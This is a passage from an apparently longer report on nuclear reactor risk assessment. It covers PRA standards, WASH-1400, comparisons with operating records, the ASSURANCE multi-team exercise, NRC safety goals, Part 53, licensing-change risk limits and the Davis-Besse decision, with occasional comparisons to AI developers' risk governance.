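The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish a joint standard for reactor PRAs. It sets requirements for calculating CDF and LERF for a reactor at power and requires a peer review, in which qualified engineers check the PRA against the standard and record the PRA's strengths and weaknesses. Reactor owners' groups and other industry organisations developed the review process.

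The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), endorses the standard and the review process, with some exceptions. If an owner follows the guide, the NRC's staff can concentrate on the PRA's key assumptions and on relevant problems that the peer reviewers found, instead of examining the whole PRA in depth. The guide is voluntary, but an owner who uses another approach has to show that it is good enough. The staff may look more closely at new methods or unusual requests.

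A common standard makes results easier to compare, because analysts can no longer choose their own definitions and methods, but it doesn't guarantee that the results are accurate. If the standard allowed a method that underestimated fire risk, every plant that used that method could pass peer review and still report too low a risk. The standard requires analysts to describe the uncertainties in their work, but not to quantify them.

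### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, had no such standard to follow. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the NRC's predecessor, had asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that no earlier regulatory report had been received more harshly. Critics attacked the study's incomplete data, faulty calculations, limited peer review and unsound comparisons with other risks.

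The study estimated about 5 accidents per 1,000 years for a fleet of 100 reactors, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). This equals today's American average, but Siu and colleagues call the match largely a coincidence. Modern estimates include earthquakes, fires and floods, which the 1975 figure left out, and owners have since improved their plants.

In 1977 the NRC appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. According to the NRC's summary, they also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms, and that the text was so unclear that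 reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. They still thought the method worth using. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the committee had commended both the method and the attempt.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the NRC as also saying that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

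The nuclear industry's supporters disagreed with Lewis about the probabilities but agreed that the study understated the uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, six months after the Lewis report. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The rules then focused on the sudden break of a large pipe. As Siu and colleagues recount, the Reactor Safety Study had found that smaller leaks could contribute more to the risk, and that human error deserved much more attention. The accident supported both findings. The NRC later noted that both major investigations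 had recommended wider use of PRA.

We can learn less from the accident about the study's total. American plants had accumulated 3,840 reactor-years by about 2012. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core-damage accident in that time would be 17%, so one accident is a little unlucky but not enough to reject the estimate. If the true frequency were 12 times lower, as the industry's argument might suggest, the chance would be only 1.6%. Three Mile Island is therefore some evidence against the view that the study was far too pessimistic, but it can't establish much more about the total.

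### Comparing PRAs with the operating record

After Fukushima, several researchers estimated CDF without any model, by dividing the number of past accidents by the number of reactor-years. Siu and colleagues compared the estimates, including two by Cochran and one by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, and made their own for the United States:

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Accident rate per reactor-year |
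|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011, worldwide | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Cochran, 2012, worldwide, without doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012, worldwide, most severe accidents only | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| American light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |

These rates are all about 5 to 15 times the average from recent American PRAs. Lelieveld and colleagues thought their own result was somewhat too high and lowered it to about 1 in 5,000, which is still four times the PRA average.

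Much of the variation comes from disagreement about which accidents to include. Cochran's list of 11 includes early and experimental reactors, such as the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, as well as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The list of six keeps only one early case, a partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Researchers also disagree about how to count Fukushima, where one tsunami led to core damage in three reactors. Cochran counted three accidents. Kaiser counted one, for a total of three with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which gave a rate of about 1 in 5,000. Counting Fukushima as three makes sense for estimating how many cores will be damaged, but it treats the effects of one tsunami as three independent pieces of evidence.

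Siu and colleagues object to the whole approach because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. Even among American boiling-water reactors, the highest PRA estimate is about 20 times the lowest. Chernobyl's design was very different from that of any American power reactor. Owners have also changed their plants in response to accidents and PRAs, so a rate based on the 1970s and 1980s may be too high for the same plants today.

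This is a good reason not to apply a worldwide average to a particular reactor, but it doesn't show that the PRAs are right. If every reactor in the world had matched the recent American average, 15,400 reactor-years would have produced 0.77 damaged cores on average, but the shorter of Cochran's lists has six. The world's reactors may have been much more dangerous than modern American ones, the PRAs may be too optimistic, or both. A count of accidents can't separate these explanations. People could also have argued before Fukushima that the industry had learned from Chernobyl. Siu and colleagues accept that large gaps between the two kinds of estimate should lead analysts to re-examine their methods.

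The American record alone is too short to show whether the PRA estimates are accurate. With one accident, the 90% range for CDF runs from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, which easily includes the PRA average. The record is even less informative about large early releases, because the United States has never had one. The same method gives a 90% range from 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000, and the lower end depends heavily on what the analyst assumed before looking at the data. The data stop in about 2012, and each later year without an accident would lower these estimates a little.

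### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Another way to test risk assessment is to have several teams assess the same plant. The European Union paid for such an exercise, ASSURANCE, between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from government bodies, research institutes, a university and a consultancy assessed a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas. The teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff. Six of them calculated accident frequencies, while the seventh counted the separate safeguards that would have to fail for an accident to happen.

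For some accidents, the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. Estimates for the rupture of one pipe ranged from 2 in 100 million to 4 in 10,000 per year, partly because one team had assessed 10 metres of the pipe and others up to 900 metres, and the teams disagreed about how many hours a year it was in use. When the organisers told all the teams to assume the same length and hours, the estimates for this pipe came within a factor of six of each other.

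For most other accidents, the teams' estimates still differed by a factor of between ten and a few hundred after this correction. The teams had used different databases, picked different numbers from the same database, or considered different causes of failure. The largest remaining gap, a factor of 14,000, was for a rupture or disconnection at the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks. One team had included causes such as a truck driving off too early. It found no data for these causes and had to guess, and the guesses accounted for most of its estimate. The other teams' lower estimates may not have been better, since leaving out a cause amounts to assuming it never happens.

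The teams also disagreed about the consequences. They estimated how far from a ruptured ship's tank the ammonia cloud would still have a 1% chance of killing someone, and their answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. They had different views on how much ammonia would dissolve in the water.

Such differences can change a regulator's decision. Under the Dutch rules of the time, an existing plant could not expose a neighbour to a risk of death above 1 in 100,000 per year. Five teams produced maps that could be compared, showing the area where the risk would exceed that level. The average radius of this area was 125 metres for one team, between 530 and 565 metres for three others, and 1,310 metres for the last. A house 900 metres from the plant would be acceptable according to four of the teams and unacceptable according to the fifth.

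The teams agreed much better on which accidents were most likely. In the corrected results, all six teams that calculated frequencies ranked a failure of the ship's unloading arm first. Five ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last or second to last, but the sixth ranked it fourth out of eleven. The team that only counted safeguards had rated the tank rupture among the most likely accidents, because few safeguards protected against it. Its method did not consider how reliable each safeguard was.

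Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team gave an error range with its result. These ranges were much narrower than the differences between the teams' results. Lewis's committee had made the same complaint about the Reactor Safety Study. A team's error range reflects its doubts about its own inputs, but usually doesn't account for the fact that another competent team would have built a different model.

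### Ranking weaknesses and meeting a limit

Defenders of PRA often reply that its main use is to find and rank a plant's weaknesses, which it can do even if the total is unreliable. The Reactor Safety Study and ASSURANCE both give this view some support. Siu and colleagues don't consider the numbers meaningless, as some people do, but they agree that a change in CDF is less sensitive to many uncertainties than the CDF itself. An analyst who calculates the risk before and after a modification uses nearly the same model twice, so many of its errors affect both results equally.

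The plant with two diesel generators is a case where this works. With the 5% shared cause, its core damage frequency is 6.9 in a million. A third generator would reduce this to 4.6 in a million, while training that halved the operators' failure rate would reduce it to 3.5. Training is the better choice, even if the analysts have underestimated the frequency of grid failures tenfold, because correcting that error would multiply both results by ten.

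An error in the common-cause estimate can reverse the ranking. If the shared proportion is actually 1%, the third generator lowers the frequency to 1.0 in a million and the training lowers it only to 1.8 in a million. A ranking is therefore reliable when the errors affect all the options in the same way, though it still leaves out any accident that nobody listed.

Comparing a total with a fixed limit is harder because no errors cancel. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, a plant's median estimate is half that, and the uncertainty is lognormal, as analysts often assume. If the upper end of the 90% range is ten times the lower end, there is a 16% chance that the true frequency is above the limit. If the upper end is 100 times the lower end, the chance is 31%. For a plant whose median estimate is a tenth of the limit, these chances fall to about 0.05% and 5%.

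A regulator can therefore learn much more from a total far below the limit than from one just below it. The margin needed depends on all the uncertainty, including errors that the published range leaves out. In ASSURANCE, competent teams with the same information and agreed assumptions still often produced accident likelihoods that differed more than tenfold.

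## How the US nuclear regulator set an acceptable level of risk

The NRC's working limit for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Such a limit depends on how much risk a reactor's neighbours should have to bear, which engineering alone can't determine. The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer this question, often put as "how safe is safe enough?", by measuring the risks society already accepts.

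### Starr's comparison with everyday risks

In 1969 Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits in dollars. He assumed that accident records reveal which risks the public will accept, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power. They seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. The acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

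Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, the acceptable risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify only 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary risks, Starr had four data points but had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards. The other three gave a sixth-power relationship, so doubling the benefit would justify 64 times the risk. The two curves also crossed, which left little basis for a fixed ratio of 1,000 between them. Some of the data points were also doubtful. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another plausible method gave about $100.

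Otway and Cohen also questioned whether past behaviour shows what people find acceptable. Starr had noted that Americans travelled more by car as driving became safer, until the risk was close to that from disease. But Americans were also getting richer, and many may have bought cars because they could now afford them. People also often misjudge risks, so an accident record doesn't show how much risk they believed they were accepting. Starr had included caveats about his results, but others tended to leave them out when they cited him.

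The NRC eventually set its goals at a small fraction of the risks that people near a reactor already face. This comparison is more modest because it doesn't require showing that those people have accepted the risks.

### Early proposals for a safety goal

American reactor regulation had no stated level of acceptable risk for its first two decades, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both recommended that the agency explain its safety philosophy more clearly. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts, proposed a first set of numerical goals in 1980.

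For each kind of risk, the committee proposed a limit that no plant could exceed and a lower level to aim for. It set these levels for delayed cancer deaths partly by comparing nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, roughly a year's output from a large power station. The committee proposed a limit of 10 deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount, and a goal of fewer than 2.

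It also proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. Under this rule, Kaplan and Garrick's accident that kills 10,000 people once in 100,000 years counts about six times as heavily as their accident that kills one person every ten years. The NRC's final policy has no such weighting.

Other proposals differed widely. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed neighbour. Starr, who by then worked at the electricity industry's research institute, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million. He argued that protecting their investment would often require owners to meet a stricter standard than protecting the public would. This could motivate owners to prevent core damage, but Starr recognised that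 it gave them much less reason to pay for equipment that protects only the public, such as the containment, so he wanted the NRC to set the requirements for that equipment.

### The two goals and the two health objectives

The NRC proposed its own goals in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years from 1983, and issued its final Safety Goal Policy Statement in August 1986. The statement has two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from the operation of nuclear plants. The second is that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or less than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

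Two quantitative health objectives give these goals a numerical meaning:

- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

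The resulting numbers depend on American death rates. The figures that regulators use correspond to about 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 people each year and about 2 cancer deaths per 1,000:

prompt death: 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year, or 1 in 2 million

fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million per year, or 1 in 500,000

The Commission chose 0.1% because it thought that, at that level, people living or working near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it. It did not claim that anything above 0.1% would be significant. The choice was a judgement, and 0.5% or 0.05% would have been just as consistent with the words "no significant additional risk".

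### What the health objectives leave out

Both objectives limit the average risk to an individual, so they don't depend on how many people live near the plant. If 100,000 people live within 10 miles, about 200 of them die of cancer in a normal year, and the cancer objective allows the plant to add an average of 0.2 deaths a year. One accident every 10,000 years that eventually killed 2,000 of them would reach that limit. If a million people lived there, the same objective would allow an equally frequent accident that killed 20,000. The second qualitative goal addresses the risk to society, but the Commission gave it no separate number. The advisory committee had pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective was really a limit on individual risk.

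In its drafts, the Commission averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a reactor, but it reduced the distance to 10 miles in the final version. People close to a reactor generally face more risk than those far away, so averaging over the larger area would have made the objective easier to meet.

The health objectives also exclude the loss of land and homes, which was hard to defend after Chernobyl. The NRC's staff acknowledged in 1997 that contaminated land could be one of an accident's main harms to society, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because the methods for predicting contamination were too weak. The question returned after Fukushima, because an accident with an early evacuation could cause few or no early deaths and still empty whole towns. A majority of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore changing its rules, but in 2013 the Commission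 chose only to update its guidance on costs and benefits. It said economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as the protection of health and safety.

The goals also excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. In its 1983 statement, the Commission said it had no basis for measuring these risks and would do everything necessary to keep them very low. AI developers face the same difficulty with some of their main threats, such as a person deliberately using a model to make a biological weapon.

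### From risk of death to limits on the reactor

A plant's owner can't easily check a neighbour's risk of death, which depends on the weather, the evacuation and the local population as well as the reactor. So the NRC looked for simpler measures that would show whether a plant met the health objectives.

The regulator's first attempt failed. The 1986 statement included a guideline that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". In 1989 the staff suggested defining it as any release that could cause one early death outside the site. By 1993 they had concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop trying to define it.

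For example, if 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release kills one of them, the average person's chance of dying in that release is 1 in 1,000. At one release per million years, the average yearly risk is 1 in a billion, which is 500 times lower than the objective allows.

The measure that replaced it, large early release frequency, came from a 1995 guide by the electricity industry's research institute. In 1997 the NRC's staff proposed a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which existing risk assessments suggested was low enough to meet the objective for prompt deaths without being unduly strict. The link between the two is a multiplication:

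risk of prompt death = frequency of large early release × chance that an average neighbour dies if it happens

The result stays within 5 in 10 million at the guideline frequency only if the last factor, the chance of death, is at most 5%. That is plausible, because the wind carries most of the radioactivity in one direction and some people will escape or take shelter. But the 5% figure is an assumption about the site as well as the reactor. If an evacuation route were blocked and the chance of death rose to 20%, the risk from a plant exactly at the guideline would be four times the health objective.

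At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the cancer objective is met if an average person within 10 miles has at most a 2% chance of dying of cancer caused by each accident. Most core damage accidents should do much less harm, because the containment should keep in most of the radioactive material.

The health calculation shows that the limit of 1 in 10,000 is consistent with the health objectives, but regulators chose that number for other reasons, and it is older than the final objectives. The advisory committee used it as a goal for large-scale fuel melting in 1980. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed the same figure so that the country would have an accident like Three Mile Island only once in several decades, and also mentioned the stress and financial cost of such accidents. The Commission included the number in its 1982 and 1983 drafts, left it out of the final statement,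 and in 1990 called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

Having two limits also supports defence in depth. A plant at both limits has a containment that prevents a large early release in nine out of ten core damage accidents. However, a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 and a containment that always fails early also meets both limits, even though its neighbours' safety depends entirely on preventing core damage. The advisory committee therefore favoured a separate test, under which the containment should fail in at most one in ten core damage accidents. The first plant would just pass this test and the second would fail badly.

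Both limits apply to each reactor separately. Four reactors on one site could each meet the limits while together exposing the neighbours to about four times the risk from a single reactor.

### Why meeting the goals is not a legal requirement

The Commission did not make the two limits a test that plants must pass. In 1990 it reported that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives required, but it still decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The legal standard comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires the regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define the phrase. In practice the NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the regulations, and it can demand more if it discovers a new hazard.

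The advisory committee argued that the NRC should judge its regulations by whether the plants built under them, taken as a class, meet the safety goals. The Commission agreed to use the goals when developing regulations, but decided to keep judging adequate protection case by case and saw no need for a general definition. A plant that misses a safety goal therefore doesn't automatically lose its licence, and meeting the goals doesn't entitle an applicant to one.

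In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The court read the Atomic Energy Act as setting a minimum level of safety that every plant must provide. This did not mean zero risk, and the NRC could still use its judgement to decide where the minimum lies. The NRC has a separate power to require improvements beyond adequate protection, and it may consider cost when it uses that power. The court struck down the agency's 1985 rule on upgrades to existing plants because the rule did not clearly limit the use of cost to these further improvements.

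Under the rewritten rule, the NRC can impose an upgrade beyond adequate protection only if it would substantially increase safety and the increase justifies the cost. The staff use the safety goals to help decide what counts as substantial. A reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per year clearly qualifies. For smaller reductions, the staff also consider how likely the containment is to fail.

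In 1983 the Commission adopted a trial value of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided, to compare costs with benefits. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and one person-rem is one person receiving one rem. At that value, an upgrade expected to avoid 50 person-rem a year for 20 years would be worth $1 million. If it cost $3 million, the NRC could not normally justify it as an extra improvement. But if the NRC found that the plant was inadequately protected without the upgrade, the owner would have to pay the $3 million or shut down.

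This gives an agency worried about cost a reason to classify an upgrade as going beyond adequate protection. Outsiders will find such a decision hard to challenge, because adequate protection has no numerical definition.

The Commission has also been reluctant to tighten the goals as technology improves. Around 1990, the industry set itself a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 per year for new designs, ten times stricter than the NRC's benchmark. The Commission applauded the target but refused to require it. In 2001 it rejected a revision to the policy statement that would have added the limits for core damage and large early release, and the 1986 text remains unchanged.

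### Part 53 and risk tests proposed by applicants

The core damage limit was designed for reactors cooled by ordinary water, with solid fuel that can melt. It doesn't fit some newer designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would work for any technology. Those rules, known as Part 53, became final in March 2026, and developers can use them instead of the older ones.

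The NRC's staff first wanted to make the health objectives binding. Their drafts would have required applicants, for the first time, to show that their plants met these objectives, according to *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024). White, who works for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, objected that this would effectively force every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even if a simpler analysis could show that the plant was safe. The commissioners rejected the staff's approach. One of them, David Wright, proposed letting each applicant define its own measure of risk, which could be the health objectives, core damage frequency or something new.

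The final rule follows this idea but keeps some fixed limits. For accidents that a plant's safety systems must be designed to handle, the dose limit is 25 rem at set boundaries around the reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary. For other events, applicants propose "comprehensive risk metrics", which measure the plant's overall risk, and "risk performance objectives", which are the levels it should achieve. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC has said these objectives are not a "real-time requirement". They therefore work more as a test of the design than as a limit that operators must monitor daily.

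Part 53 also gives applicants more freedom in how they show that a plant is safe. The NRC's *Part 53* overview explains that applicants can use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method or a combination. They no longer have to meet the single-failure criterion, an older rule that a safety system must still work if any one component fails. They can also propose a site in a densely populated area by comparing the risks to society with the benefits. Earlier rules favoured remote sites, which kept the number of people at risk low, although the health objectives did not limit that number.

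The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* calls the rule the most significant modernisation of reactor licensing in decades, but says it still does not clearly define "safe enough". The institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, says that applicants previously had to meet a standard and now must also define one. It expects most to choose established benchmarks, because a new measure might not satisfy the NRC. The health objectives would then be an implicit standard, without the predictability of an explicit one.

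There is good reason to expect this, because the NRC based Part 53 largely on an industry-led method that already includes the health objectives. Designers plot each type of accident on a chart of frequency against radiation dose, where the acceptable frequency falls as the dose rises. They then check that the total risk from all the accidents stays below 5 in 10 million per year for early death and 2 in a million per year for fatal cancer. Both limits follow from the 1986 statement.

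In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on a *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), DG-1443, which describes ways of developing the metrics and objectives that its staff would accept. Such guides are voluntary, but in practice the acceptable level of risk for new reactors may depend heavily on this one, which is easier to change than a regulation. Applicants still can't approve their own metrics and objectives, whereas AI developers can set their capability thresholds without anyone else's agreement.

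### Executive Order 14300 and the demand for power

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations much more broadly. It also affected which documents the NRC's independent advisory committee reviews. *June 2026 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Full Committee Meeting* (Bailey, 2026) shows that the committee followed the order's direction and declined to review three technical documents because they raised nothing "unique, novel, or noteworthy". The committee did ask to see DG-1443 after the public comments and before the NRC completes it.

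The order also directed the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" requires operators to reduce exposure below the legal limits where practical. According to the order, the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to absurd results, such as protecting people from less radiation than they receive from nature. The NRC had defended the model in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abandon it.

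Using a different model of radiation's cancer risk could change whether a plant meets the cancer objective. Consider an accident that gives 100,000 people a dose of 1 rem each. Under the linear model, at a standard estimate of about 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, roughly 50 of them would eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation. If analysts assumed instead that doses below 5 rem are harmless, they would count no deaths. The plant would appear safer, and the calculated benefit of safety upgrades would fall, without any change to the plant's equipment or the 0.1% objective. Whether this corrected an error or hid a risk would depend on the actual effects of low doses, which are hard to measure because any extra cancers are few compared with the normal number.

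The order cites AI's energy needs as one reason to expand nuclear power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that AI's demand for electricity is weakening nuclear safety standards. That demand is a legitimate reason to license reactors faster or hire more reviewers. But it doesn't change how much harm a given dose of radiation does, and under the 1987 ruling the regulator can't lower the level of protection that counts as adequate to meet a need for cheap power.

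## How a risk estimate enters a nuclear licensing decision

The NRC applies its limits for core damage and large early release when an owner wants to make a change, such as testing some valves less often or running the plant longer while a pump is under repair. If the change would alter the terms of the plant's licence, the owner must get the NRC's approval and can support the request with a PRA. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 explains how its staff judge such requests. Like the NRC's other guides, it is voluntary.

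### The five principles

The staff expect a change to satisfy five principles:

1. It complies with the current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the fourth principle has numerical limits on risk. The others are meant to protect the public if the estimate is wrong. Under the second, for example, an owner shouldn't rely too heavily on extra inspections or manual actions to make up for weaker equipment. Under the fifth, the owner has to track how well the equipment works, to catch any deterioration long before it endangers anyone.

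The NRC considered letting plant owners drop costly measures that were not needed for adequate protection of the public. It chose instead to permit only small increases in risk, because the risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

### Limits on added risk

The fourth principle has one set of limits for core damage frequency and another, ten times lower, for large early release frequency. A change that increases risk must satisfy both:

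| Added core damage frequency per year | Added large early release frequency per year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the request, usually without asking for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early release |
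| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 30 in a million, and its owner wants to make a change that would add 4 in a million. The increase falls in the middle row, and the new total of 34 in a million is about a third of the limit, so the NRC would consider the request.

The change must also pass the test for large early releases. If one in ten of the added accidents led to such a release, the increase would be 0.4 in a million, again in the middle row. If half of them did, the increase would be 2 in a million, and the NRC would not normally consider the change.

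The condition on total risk prevents an owner from dismissing an increase as small compared with the plant's existing risk. Even for the smallest increases, if a plant's total risk appears to be well above the limit, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce it. The marginal risk tests that some AI developers use set no limit on total risk.

### Why the NRC tracks cumulative changes

If the owner in the example made ten changes that each added 4 in a million, the plant's core damage frequency would rise from 3 in 100,000 to 7 in 100,000. Each change would pass on its own, even though together they would more than double the risk. If the owner asked for all ten at once, the increase of 40 in a million would be four times the most that the NRC normally considers. If the owner kept making such changes one at a time, the plant would not exceed the limit on the total until the eighteenth.

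The NRC asks plant owners to report the risk effects of earlier licensing change requests that their probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does not yet include. The NRC's guide sets no separate limit on the sum of the risk increases from these changes. Staff use the record to judge the trend in risk and to see whether an owner uses PRA to reduce risk as well as to justify increases.

Changes can also interact. Suppose an accident needs a disturbance that happens once in 100 years and the failure of two safety systems, each with a 1% chance of failing. The accident's frequency is then 1 in a million per year. Doubling the chance that either system fails adds 1 in a million, but doubling both quadruples the frequency, which adds 3 in a million. An owner who assessed the two changes separately would expect a combined increase of only 2 in a million.

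Owners may combine changes in one request so that reductions in risk offset increases. But under the guide, they should not raise the risk from fairly likely events in exchange for lowering the risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Risk estimates are also more realistic for some hazards than for others, so a calculated reduction in one may not cancel an increase in another.

### Approximate limits for the regulator, fixed limits for owners

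The guide describes the lines between the rows of the table as "intentionally blurry". A PRA is not accurate enough to distinguish an increase of 9 in a million from one of 11 in a million. The NRC can accept a request slightly above a line, perhaps because the analysts made cautious assumptions or the model leaves out a benefit. It can also refuse one below a line because of the plant's inspection record or weak defence in depth. The staff and their managers examine a result more carefully the closer it is to a line.

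The NRC lets owners approve certain kinds of change themselves, but only within fixed limits. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the owner can't decide that the excess is unimportant, but can send the case to the NRC with more information. Fixed limits are sensible here because an owner who would save money from a change has a reason to interpret an approximate limit generously. Anthropic, by contrast, approves its own risk assessments without any numerical limit.

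### The decision to keep Davis-Besse running

In 2001 the NRC used the guide to decide whether Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, could safely keep running. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the decision in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode steel if it leaks. The water was under high pressure in a steel vessel, and tubes called nozzles passed through the vessel's lid, or head. In 2001, cracked nozzles were found at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. A crack running around a nozzle could let the pressure eject it, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

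That August the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. The manufacturer of Davis-Besse's reactor had built six others, and all six had cracked, leaking nozzles.

The NRC had no specific procedure for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so the staff borrowed Regulatory Guide 1.174. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the guide's five principles. The required inspections could miss small leaks, so the staff could not be sure of the plant's defence in depth, safety margins or monitoring. The risk estimate was also close to an unacceptable level and very uncertain. The staff later decided that the plant probably also failed the fifth principle, compliance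 with the regulations. On 21 November the commissioners received a draft order to shut down the plant.

A week later FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling by hand. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing", since seven weeks at a slightly lower temperature would hardly slow a crack. The NRC accepted the offer within days and dropped the order.

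The NRC had estimated the added risk by multiplying two numbers. One was the frequency of a nozzle failure that would drain cooling water, about 1 in 50 per year. The other was FirstEnergy's estimate of the chance that such a leak would lead to core damage, about 1 in 370:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

This increase of 54 in a million was more than five times the largest increase the NRC normally considers. The plant's existing estimate was between 40 and 66 in a million, so the new total would be between 94 and 120 in a million, close to or above the limit of 100. The NRC calculated that the seven-week delay added about 5 in a million to the probability of core damage, although scaling the increase of 54 in a million to seven weeks gives about 7. Even the lower figure was ten times the acceptable level suggested in the NRC's guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules.

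In a draft note, *Status of the Staff's Review*, NRC staff acknowledged that the risk could exceed the normal guidelines for core damage but judged that it would not be an "undue risk" to the public. The estimates for large early release were generally within the limits because Davis-Besse had a large containment. NRC officials also told GAO that the situation was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

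### The cavity in the reactor vessel head

On 7 March 2002, after the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Boric acid from a cracked nozzle had eaten through the six-inch-thick steel, probably over several years, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, preventing a meltdown would have depended on the backup safety systems. FirstEnergy did not get permission to restart the reactor until March 2004.

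### What was wrong with the model

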